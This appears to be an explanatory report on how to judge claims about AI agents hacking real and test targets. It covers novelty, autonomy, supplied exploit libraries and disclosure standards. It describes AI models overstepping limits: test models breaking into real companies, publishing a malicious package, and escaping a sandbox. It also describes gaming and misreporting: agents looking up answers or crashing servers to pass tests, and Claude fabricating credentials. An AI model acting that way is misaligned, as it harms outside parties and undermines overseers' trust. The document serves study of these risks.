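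A flaw can also be new even if older tools could have found it. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview and with up to $100 million in credits for using it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a whole project. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that other AI tools had already examined.

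Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its advantage over earlier models in this was unclear. The evidence that it was better at writing exploits is much stronger. Across about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, it was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same set of Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Because the flaws were the same, the improvement must have been in exploiting them.

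### Human experts recombine too

Human experts also mostly recombine known steps, which is one reply to the charge of "mere recombination". Trail of Bits' *Stranger Strings* (2022) describes how researchers read about a flaw in the web language PHP, thought it a perfect candidate for variant analysis, and ended up finding an exploitable flaw in SQLite. Two years later, the AI agent Big Sleep used much the same method on SQLite. If the human finding was a discovery, it is hard to see why the agent's was not. Findings at higher grades also contain known elements. Spectre extracted secrets through differences in memory timing, which attackers had exploited for years, and the HAWK attack completed an argument that people had half finished.

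So recombination is a poor reason to dismiss a result, but that doesn't show that an agent recombined anything. It may have retrieved the whole attack from its knowledge base or its training, and only evidence from the run can show which happened. Trail of Bits told its readers which flaw had given its researchers the idea, but a model may not mention its source.

The comparison also doesn't justify claiming that AI can do everything human experts can. Most experts never invent a new class of attack, but a few have, and finding many familiar flaws in new places is not evidence that a model could do the same.

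The comparison also leaves out the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran their system on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Few teams of people could examine one program a thousand times. A model no more inventive than a competent researcher could still find far more, because it can try familiar ideas in places that people never get round to checking.

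### Harm without novelty

Another argument is that novelty hardly matters because old flaws cause so much of the harm. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that developers have disclosed but some users have not patched. If the library has not installed May's patch, rerunning the public PoC can expose its whole membership list, while the lattice attack, which is among the most original results discussed here, currently endangers nobody.

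The argument is right about damage to unpatched systems, and a reported attack can be alarming without being new. But novelty helps predict which defences will work. The library can install the patch to stop a rerun of a published exploit, and a detector that recognises the exploit may also catch it. An adapted exploit may get past the detector, but the patch still works if it repairs the underlying mistake. An unreported flaw has no patch, so the library depends on more general protections, which can be effective. Mythos Preview found a number of Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because the kernel has several layers of defence.

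Chains of flaws undermine the common practice of repairing only those that look serious. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both tested Mythos Preview and reported that it joined low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits, which helped them decide which minor flaws to repair. Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken defences that mainly make an attack tedious, since models can work through such steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to remain important. A new technique can defeat a barrier that everyone trusted, and then the only remedy may be to replace the design. CIRG therefore recommends combining cryptographic schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which one scheme can be replaced quickly.

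Novelty also affects how far an agent's record applies to unfamiliar software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models do best on software resembling what they were trained on, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, and less well on software such as medical device firmware and industrial control systems. PentestGPT v2's failure on an undocumented game protocol is consistent with this. But Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and smartphone firmware, after first having to reconstruct the source code. A great deal has been written publicly about similar products, however.

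The library's booking application falls in between. Hardly anyone has written about it, so a model's training data would contain little about its particular rules. But it is also a web application with a login page, and models have been trained on thousands of those.

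## Reports of AI-run attacks on real targets

Claims of autonomy, capability and novelty are harder to check in reports of real attacks than in laboratory tests, because attackers don't run ablations or publish their agents' traces. Investigators have to work out what an AI did from whatever they can recover, which may be an agent's session log or only a server with stolen data on it.

### An agent with red-teaming notes

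The most detailed evidence comes from a case that was discovered by accident. An attacker in China sent an agent a command over Telegram, and the agent started a file server in the wrong folder. This made the attacker's whole workspace public, including exploit scripts, target lists and the agent's session logs. Unit 42 then studied the exposed files.

The agent ran on the model DeepSeek in an open-source framework called Hermes Agent, with three "red-teaming" skills. (A red team attacks an organisation with its permission, to test its defences.) One skill came with the framework and was for getting language models to ignore their safety rules. The attacker had added the other two, which covered a particular kind of unprotected web connection and a search service for exposed systems.

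The agent had three attack notes, but only one was about breaking into a target. The exploits it tried in the recovered session, from 7 May 2026, were public proofs of concept that it downloaded from GitHub during the run. An experimenter who deleted the notes but left the internet connection on would have removed the less important source of knowledge.

The agent first tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, but the one vulnerable target was not set up as the exploit required. The agent then compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because its proof-of-concept exploit had 258 stars on GitHub. Of 25,209 n8n systems visible in China, it sampled about 100, contacted about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that worked without a login.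 The agent found no such form on these three systems or on more than 50 others, and the recovered log ends there.

The attacker seems to have left the agent alone after setting the task, so the claim of autonomy is fairly well supported. The flaws and exploits were public, so the techniques were not new. The evidence of capability is weak. Unit 42 calls the workflow a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability" and considers the failure narrow, because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. But the agent looked for such targets and found none, which suggests they are fairly rare.

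The same attacker had more success in separate campaigns that Unit 42 classes as manual, taking data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a networking product, and running commands on 11 servers for Marimo, a programming tool. AI may have helped with these too. The attacker had given OpenAI's coding agent Codex full access to the exploit folders, which Unit 42 points out match the successful campaigns. The attacker had also limited Codex's record-keeping, and no chat logs survive.

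The attacker in the six-hour credential thefts described earlier also relied on written attack instructions, or playbooks. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker combined them with a coding chatbot and a simple prompt. How much the playbooks helped depends on their contents, since a list of places where companies tend to leave passwords would help far more than a general instruction to scan and report.

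### How much of the work people did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six key decisions in each campaign and that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, the best-known figure for an AI's share of a real attack.

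A percentage like this depends on what people count as work. If an agent sends 995 requests and a person makes five decisions, the agent has carried out 99.5% of the steps. But those five decisions might include which company to attack, whether to use a stolen password and what to take. Anthropic's two figures together are more informative than the percentage alone.

Anthropic also wrote that the attackers relied mostly on open-source hacking tools. It reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work. Somebody therefore had to check Claude's results, which limited its autonomy even if the checking took little time.

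Outside researchers criticised the report soon after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. AISI's tests a year later weakened Tentler's objection, because models broke into a whole simulated network unaided. Beaumont's objection is still valid, because without such traces outsiders had little way to confirm what happened inside the targets. Anthropic could see what the attackers typed and how Claude responded, so it could judge how they divided the work better than it could judge the damage.

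A year later, Google made the stronger claim that exploit_agent, the system that turns patches into exploits, ran without a human at any stage of the intrusion. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the company had said two months earlier that it had not observed a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

Other descriptions of the same finding are more cautious. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) quotes Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, who spoke only of an "attempted break-in" that the system could make from a new patch with nobody directing the individual steps. Mancini's *Google* (2026) reports that the company placed the threat at "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved.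 Google's Stage 5 differs from Level 5 on Mayoral-Vilches's scale, which requires that no human be involved.

These descriptions are compatible if the operator set up the system and chose its general direction, then left it to run. Data on the server suggested a focus on French media, entertainment and education websites, which looks more like a person's choice than an accident of the software. "Without human involvement" would then apply only to the individual intrusions, not to the campaign as a whole.

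Attacks that a newspaper could call "AI attacks" can differ widely in how they divide the work between people and AI. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes three servers that attackers left exposed, which TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found while investigating attacks on Japan. On one, the platform CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to writing the final report. On another, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building. On the third, an experienced operator had apparently used AI only to write scripts, in at least six campaigns between January and October 2026.

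### Attempts and break-ins

Autonomous attacks can fail, and several reports omit the success rate. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google found victims' data on the exploit_agent server but did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached.

The stolen data is good evidence that somebody broke in, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent's own exploits did it, because Otto reports that the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, hidden pages that let an intruder control a website. One script erased rival attackers' webshells, so some victims may have been easy to break into by other means. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age that the attacker had used language models to automate every step up to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. Google may well have logs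 that establish this.

TrendAI found that at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, "were subjected to validation activity" in a short period in October 2026. For each, the CyberStrikeAI platform had produced a report in the same format and an index of evidence. "Validation" could mean anything from confirming that a server had a certain weakness to breaking in through it, so these figures don't show that the agents hacked 19 organisations.

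A campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America provides better evidence that CyberStrikeAI can do damage. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described attackers using the tool after they had gained access. The Hacker News reports that they went from reconnaissance to control of the organisation's whole Windows network. CyberStrikeAI got middling results on the original challenges that Peng and colleagues used, where its knowledge base did not help. It may be better suited to real targets with known flaws and reused passwords.

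ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version two months later. GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies of the project by October, so the withdrawal probably did little to keep it from attackers.

The clearest count of such attacks comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 examined 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. According to *Six Months Later* (Zafar, 2026), the company found six runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection on.

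Four of the six runs involved the same company, whose domain happened to share a name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, including one belonging to a security company. In the last run, after failing to find its fictional target, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into an unrelated application. It stopped once it concluded that the application was not part of the exercise.

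This kind of accident happened in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That is not the models' success rate, because most of the runs presumably never involved an attempt on a real system. The incidents show that models can break into ordinary companies without anyone choosing the company or steering the attack. They are also unusually good evidence of autonomy, because nobody at Anthropic wanted the models to reach these targets.

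### Known flaws and basic techniques

Anthropic's test agents got into the three organisations mostly by exploiting basic flaws, such as weak passwords, exposed credentials and pages that required no login. Such attacks belong near the bottom of the grades of novelty described earlier. The person-led attack that TrendAI found was similar. One break-in began with a server that still had its default password.

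exploit_agent did something harder, but it also started from public information. A patch shows which lines of code the developers thought were wrong, and CyberGym's designers counted the patch among the help at their most generous level. Agents had worked from patches before, as in the kernel tests in *Patch-to-PoC*. The novelty of exploit_agent was that a criminal appeared to be running the whole process continuously against real websites.

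Some of its exploits may not have come from patches. Google's report mentions the "ease of integrating new exploits" into such frameworks, which suggests that users can add exploits from elsewhere. Any given break-in could therefore have used an exploit that the system wrote or one that somebody supplied, and only the record of that run could show which.

Google's analysts think that attackers may deliberately prefer known flaws. Riley reports their reasoning that a patch gives a model a limited amount of material to study, whereas a search for a zero-day has no obvious end. If they are right, these attacks lack novelty partly because attackers chose to save effort, and that lack is weak evidence of what the models could find.

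An attack can go from new to known within days, as happened with two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Attackers exploited the flaws as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used language models to write working exploits. The flaws were no longer new when a campaign hit hundreds of organisations four days after disclosure. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic, believes the campaign's operators also used language models to build their exploits. In one case, the attackers went from their first foothold to full administrative control in minutes.

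At least one attack is an exception to the pattern of using known flaws. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, partly by using zero-days.

### The cases compared

"Not stated" in this table means that the accounts named in the row do not give the information.

| Case | Help the AI had | What people did | What was new | Confirmed break-ins | Evidence published |
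|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign (Anthropic, 2025) | Open-source hacking tools | Chose targets and made a few key decisions in each campaign | The degree of automation | A small number, out of about 30 targets | A description, without indicators of compromise |
| DeepSeek agent in China (Unit 42) | Three skills, web access and public PoCs | Set the initial task | Neither the flaws nor the exploits | None by the agent, though the attacker had others | Log excerpts, settings and a list of the flaws |
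| exploit_agent (Otto, Riley, Matthews) | Patches; stored exploits not stated | Set up the system; anything further not stated | Possibly the exploits, but not the flaws | Number not stated | A description of the server and some of its code |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan (The Hacker News) | 44 agents; attack knowledge used not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; "validation activity" at 19 or more organisations | A description of the server's contents |
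| Anthropic's test agents (Zafar) | A hacking exercise; attack notes not stated | Set the exercise and mistakenly left internet access on | Nothing, for the most part | Three organisations | Counts and descriptions from Anthropic's own review |

### Are the reports overblown?

Critics of these reports argue that attacks that use known flaws and familiar tools are not the breakthrough that headlines suggest. They are largely right about novelty, and the reports' publishers mostly agree. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers are for the most part "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". TrendAI also finds that the types of weakness attackers look for have not changed.

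But the use of familiar tools is not evidence against autonomy or capability. An attacker that tries enough targets can succeed with known techniques. Defenders of the reports argue that the real change is in speed, scale and how little skill an attack requires, so their case depends on the evidence for each of those.

*Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, makes the best argument about scale. TrustedSec accepts that very little of the agents' network traffic is new, since the same scanners have been in use for years, but argues that following up on the results now takes less effort. An agent can investigate every odd response from a server, which people rarely have time to do. Attackers used to prefer flaws in popular products because one exploit would work on thousands of targets. A custom application offered only one victim for the same effort, so many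 were safe mainly because nobody thought them worth a day's work.

An attack is worth trying when

*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of a break-in to the attacker and *C* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose the library's membership list is worth $500 to a criminal and a day of probing its customised login page has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain is $50. If a skilled person's day costs $400, the criminal will leave the library alone. If an agent can do the same probing for $10, the library becomes a target, and so do a thousand others like it. The agent needs no new technique and no better success rate than the person.

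More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker, and both TrustedSec and Google describe the agents' activity as noisy. A noisy intrusion can still succeed if nobody is watching, as is probably the case at many small organisations. TrustedSec adds that a model can waste a lot of effort on a false lead.

The evidence on speed is mixed. The PaperCut exploits and the credential thefts were fast, but attackers were also exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, within hours of its disclosure in December 2021, before anyone had attacking agents like these. Measuring how much speed AI has added would require comparing attacks on similar flaws from before and after these agents appeared.

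Some comparisons in the reports are also too generous to the AI. Unit 42 writes that an attacker's agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. The agent had surveyed ten product families, sampled about 100 addresses and checked the versions of about 40 systems. Even 200 hours would allow two hours per address. The attacker already had scanning scripts, so it would be fairer to compare the agent with an attacker using ordinary scripts than with a person checking each address by hand.

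AI seems to have made beginners more dangerous without making skill useless. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner breached 14 companies with agents that did the legwork, although the beginner's own work had serious gaps. Italy's national cybersecurity team warned in November 2026 that agents let even poorly organised attackers reach a level of effectiveness that used to require skilled people. The RAND study of novices supports the same conclusion. Yet at least two of the attackers described here were experienced, and the one in China had more success with manual campaigns than with the unattended agent.

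Nearly everyone who publishes these reports has something to gain from them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's own AI defence product alongside the warning. Palo Alto Networks lists its relevant products in Unit 42's report, and Zafar's employer, Hadrian, sells AI penetration testing. TrendAI and TrustedSec also sell security services. Anthropic benefits when its models look capable, but its business suffers if they attack outside targets. In its account of the test agents, Anthropic stresses that the models were following their assigned task and had no goals of their own.

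These interests are a reason to look harder at the claims that serve them, such as Unit 42's account of a narrow failure or Google's announcement of an "era". They also make some admissions more credible. Palo Alto Networks gains nothing by reporting that the autonomous attacks all failed, and Google weakens its own headline when its chief analyst says the methods are mostly old. The lack of novelty is therefore among the better-supported findings in these reports, while the number of successful break-ins by agents working alone is among the least certain.

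## What a report should disclose

None of the main rules on testing AI or disclosing software flaws appears to require a report to state how many targets the agent already had exploits for. Several require related information, such as which tools the agent could use, and a report that included all of it would be clearer than most described so far. The largest gaps in the rules concern what the knowledge base contains and what the model may have remembered.

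### Laws and disclosure norms

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the process that CERT/CC's guide describes, normally keeps the details of a flaw private until a patch is ready. To write the patch, the developer needs to know which version has the flaw and how to reproduce it, but not whether an agent found the flaw alone or had a hint. The process therefore leaves no reliable record of what knowledge the agent was given.

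California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could comply without mentioning an exploit library. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these narrowly, and most of the break-ins described earlier would probably not qualify.

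Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a model report to the EU's AI Office. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), notes that the code requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the ability under test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (it comes out the same when somebody repeats the work). Nobody can reproduce a result that depends on an exploit library without the library or a good description of it, so the code at least implicitly covers supplied knowledge. But the report goes to a regulator, and people who read the headline result may never see it.

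SB 53 and the EU code apply to companies that develop models, but an exploit library is usually part of the framework, which someone else may have built. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Pettersen and Strümke (2026) built a system around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, and it found all nine flaws planted in a target. Without the framework's handcrafted components, the model found two of the nine when it only had to cite the right line of code, and none when it had to prove the flaw by crashing the program. They argue that whoever builds the framework should have the duty to assess such a system, a role that current regulation does not clearly cover. Criminals would ignore that duty, but security companies and researchers publish many of the frameworks that criminals use.

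### Standards for reporting tests

The closest thing to a suitable standard is STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues presented it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They expected extending it to cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward, but no cyber version seems to have appeared.

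Following STREAM would still improve most reports of hacking tests. For an agent, it requires a description of the framework, tools and environment. It also requires the number of runs and a measure of statistical uncertainty. The report must give the results of any ablations, such as runs with different tools, or state that there were none. A report with no ablations can still get full marks on that point by explaining why there were none.

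In one of STREAM's sample answers, a fictional developer discloses that its model could search three named scientific databases through RAG, but not how many of the test's questions the databases answered. In a hacking test, the same omission could hide whether the library had exploits for every target or for none. STREAM's summary checklist also has no item for the model's training cutoff or for help from people during a run.

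NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary, covers agents as well as models, and includes a section on reporting results. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra ability that AI gives its users. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to consider contamination and to document every change they make while refining a test, but its guide does not cover tests of agents or the interpretation of results.

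NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has dealt with supplied knowledge most directly, in its rules for agents taking CVE-Bench. Its old prompt limited agents to the information and machines provided. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new prompt lets agents download the target's source code but bars them from looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. CAISI also considers it legitimate for agents in hacking tests to consult software documentation and "cheat sheets". This distinction is sensible because a cheat sheet helps with many targets, while an exploit solves only one. Another tester could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, and readers could compare the two scores only if both testers published their rules.

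CAISI had been running a coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading the transcripts those evaluators had posted. It now encourages evaluators to share transcripts or, if they can't, the test configuration and the method they used to check for cheating.

Such checks find real cases. Hamin and Edelman, who work on CAISI's evaluations, report that in at least 4.8% of the logs from its private version of CVE-Bench, the agent succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the specified flaw. In at least 0.3% of Cybench logs, the agent succeeded by looking up the flag or a walkthrough. CAISI found four such successes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the older models it tested. An average over many models can therefore understate how often the most capable models look up answers.

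### What researchers report now

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 19 papers about 18 attack systems. Every paper gave success rates and analysed errors, about half reported the number of tokens or commands the agents used, and six of the 18 systems came with results for intermediate steps. Milner and colleagues summarise the review as finding that most such papers publish little beyond success counts, which is harsher than the review's own findings.

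Happe and Cito's review hardly examines the disclosure of knowledge supplied to the agent. Several of the systems they reviewed used retrieval, but their recommendations do not include describing the knowledge base or testing the agent without it. Three of the benchmarks they reviewed had only coarse documentation, such as the classes of attack involved, so nobody could work out how much of those targets a knowledge base covered, even with a complete copy of it.

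A one-sentence description of the agents' tools can sometimes tell readers a lot. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, states that the agents in its hacking tests had only basic tools, namely Bash and Python shells. That makes it very unlikely that they had a purpose-built exploit library. The description would be clearer still if it included which programs the shells could run and whether they could reach the internet.

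### A disclosure list

Each item in this list prevents a specific misreading. The last column shows whether investigators can usually give the same information about a real attack.

| What to disclose | The error it prevents | After a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, framework and tools | Crediting the model with work the other software did | Sometimes |
| The contents and date of the knowledge base | Taking a lookup for the agent's own idea | Only if investigators recover the files |
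| Its coverage of the targets | Expecting the same success where no stored exploit exists | Partly; they can check for public exploits |
| Results with and without it | Guessing how much the knowledge base helped | No, unless somebody rebuilds the system in a laboratory |
| What the prompt revealed | Taking the exploitation of a named flaw for the discovery of one | Only from logs |
| When each flaw became public, and the training cutoff | Taking memory for reasoning | Usually, if they know the model |
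| All attempts, as well as successes | Taking an occasional success for a reliable one | Rarely in full |
| What people did before, during and after the run | Overstating the agent's autonomy | Partly |
| Where the successes came from | Counting a leaked or copied answer as an exploit | Only from logs |
| The grade of novelty and the search behind it | Calling a known method a discovery | Usually |
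| The defences present | Expecting the same result against a guarded network | Yes, from the victim |

A report could measure coverage by counting the targets for which the knowledge base held a working exploit, only an example of a similar flaw, or neither. It should give the success rate for each group, so that readers can estimate how the agent would do on their own systems. Metasploit exploits and scanner templates also count as part of the knowledge base. Coverage has no fixed value when an agent can search the web, but the testers can list the pages it opened.

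*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) proposes separating the model's contribution from the framework's by requiring tool authors to disclose exact model versions and test at least two models. Comparing models shows how much the choice of model matters in that framework, but not how much the exploit library matters, because both models have it. Testers therefore also need an ablation that removes the library.

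A report should give the earliest public trace of a flaw that its writers could find, because the CVE date can be misleading. Researchers often choose flaws whose CVE records appeared after the model's training cutoff, but Happe and Cito point out that this assumes nobody published an exploit or research on the flaw earlier. Suppose the booking application's developer posted the patch in a public code repository in March, the model's training ended in April and the CVE record appeared in May. The CVE date would make the flaw seem too recent to be in the training data, but the data might have included the patch.

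The number of attempts matters most when any success counts. Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model. An agent with a 20% chance of success in each independent run has a chance of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of succeeding at least once in five. "Solved within five attempts" and "solves one time in five" can describe the same agent. The count should also include runs that the testers discarded, with the reasons.

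A claim of novelty is easier to check if the report describes the search behind it instead of only calling the technique "novel". A statement such as "We found no earlier report in the CVE records, the project's patches or the research literature up to 1 November" shows a sceptic where to start checking.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a news site runs the headline "AI agents exploit 90% of web vulnerabilities". The number is real, and comes from the test in which Yu and colleagues ran five frameworks on 50 targets, with and without verified exploit templates. A version with the main disclosures might read:

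> With exploit templates, the best of five AI agents exploited 45 of 50 known web flaws (90%). The same agent exploited 33 (66%) without the templates. In both cases, the testers named the flaw if the agent failed to identify it. The targets had no active defences.

If a report has room for only one line, it would still help to give both results, as in "Best AI agent exploits 45 of 50 known web flaws with templates, 33 without."

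The 66% success rate without templates also depended on hints, because the testers named the flaws the agent missed. Without templates, the agent identified 27 of the 50 flaws, so at most 27 of its 33 successes were unaided. Even if it exploited all 23 of the flaws it missed once the testers named them, the other 10 successes needed no such help. Its success rate without templates or hints was therefore between 20% and 54%. With templates, it identified 45 flaws and exploited 45, so the same reasoning gives a range of 80% to 90%.

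The paper's abstract could have misled even a careful journalist. It compares success of up to 90% "with accurate vulnerability context" to identification rates of around 50%, but the 90% is for an agent with templates and the 50% is for agents without them. With templates, the best agent's exploitation and identification rates were both 90%. Without them, they were 66% and 54%, so the gap between finding and exploiting flaws is much smaller than the abstract suggests.

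The choice of result also matters. On average, the five frameworks exploited 75% of targets with templates and 57% without. The best framework, running on the same model, exploited 81% of the full set of 70 targets with templates. Even if each of the 50 targets was an independent draw from a larger population of similar flaws, the 95% confidence interval around 90% would run from about 79% to 96%. These figures don't make the 90% wrong, but the best result is a poor starting point for a reader who wants to know what to expect from AI agents in general.

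The paper omits information needed for some disclosures, including the templates' coverage and the number of attempts per target. Yu and colleagues propose a better test for unknown flaws. When an agent fails to identify a flaw, future testers could reveal only the vulnerable page, the input involved and the general class of weakness, instead of the CVE ID. This would make it harder for the agent to retrieve a matching exploit, though it would still tell the agent a lot.

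### Openness and misuse

The most serious objection to fuller disclosure is that it could help attackers. Security researchers have argued for years about whether to publish offensive tools. Some say publication makes attacks easier, while others say defenders need the same tools and capable attackers will manage anyway. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's adversary simulation team, discusses this in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. He thinks the benefits of sharing among professionals usually outweigh the harm, but AI makes him doubt that this will stay true for much longer. Attackers once needed skill and time to turn a published technique into a working attack, which gave defenders a head start. Now the technique can enter a model's training data, and the model can do much of that work for anyone. Fussell expects the most advanced research to move into private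 groups.

His argument is strong against publishing new exploits, but most of the disclosure list consists of numbers and dates. A statement such as "the library held working exploits for 41 of the 50 targets" is very useful to readers and gives an attacker very little. The same is true of the number of attempts, the training cutoff and a list of what people did. Full traces, prompts and exploit libraries are more dangerous and are the items to withhold or delay. When a trace contains an unpatched flaw, testers can publish a cryptographic hash of the trace now and the trace itself once most users have installed the patch.

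Publishing traces can also compromise later tests, because the next model may train on them. CAISI therefore suggests that benchmark developers might share solutions only on request. But if experts publish less, a search of the public record will miss more of what they know, and a technique they kept private will look new when an AI rediscovers it.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A security company may have spent years building its exploit library, and a model developer may not want competitors to copy its framework. McCaslin and colleagues offer a workable compromise, in which the developer shows sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the public report includes that party's statement about them. For an exploit library, the reviewer could calculate the coverage and confirm it without publishing any entries. Readers would still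 have to trust the reviewer, who should therefore disclose who paid for the review and what access the company allowed.

### Cost and missing records

Extra runs can be cheap or very expensive, depending on the test. Milner and colleagues limited model costs to $3 per attempt. Under that limit, testing 50 targets five times each, with and without a knowledge base, would take 500 runs and cost at most $1,500. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, and 500 runs at that price would cost $84,000.

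Testers who can't afford the full comparison can remove the knowledge base for only 15 of the 50 targets, picked at random. With that sample, they can estimate a true success rate of 66% to within about 24 percentage points, compared with 13 points for all 50. The smaller test is imprecise but would reveal a very large effect. Testers should choose the targets before seeing any results, because removing the knowledge base only for targets where the attack succeeded would exaggerate the drop. They can also save money by checking the logs for entries that never reached the model, since those need no test.

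People who investigate real attacks have a harder problem, because money can't replace evidence the attacker has deleted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports and threat intelligence, the main evidence on attackers' use of AI, rarely allow confident attribution. What looks like the effect of AI may have another cause. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, includes evidence collection among the areas for future work, along with sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

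Different parties hold different parts of the record. The victim knows which defences were running and which systems the attacker reached. Unless the attacker ran an open model, the model's developer may have the prompts and replies, as Anthropic did in the Claude espionage campaign. Investigators may recover the knowledge base from a server, as Unit 42 did when an attacker exposed a workspace by mistake. An incident report that combined these records could cover most of the list, although combining them might take months.

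Investigators can publish a first report before they have all of this information. They can mark each item as known, estimated or unknown, and explain the basis for each estimate. An investigator who has only the victim's logs can still report that the flaw had a public exploit, that the attacker tried 40 of the victim's servers and got into two, and that nobody knows how many other organisations the attacker tried. Even a first report should describe the defences in full, because a real attack shows how they performed, which many laboratory tests can't. A company that has just been broken into can describe exactly which alarms went off and who responded.
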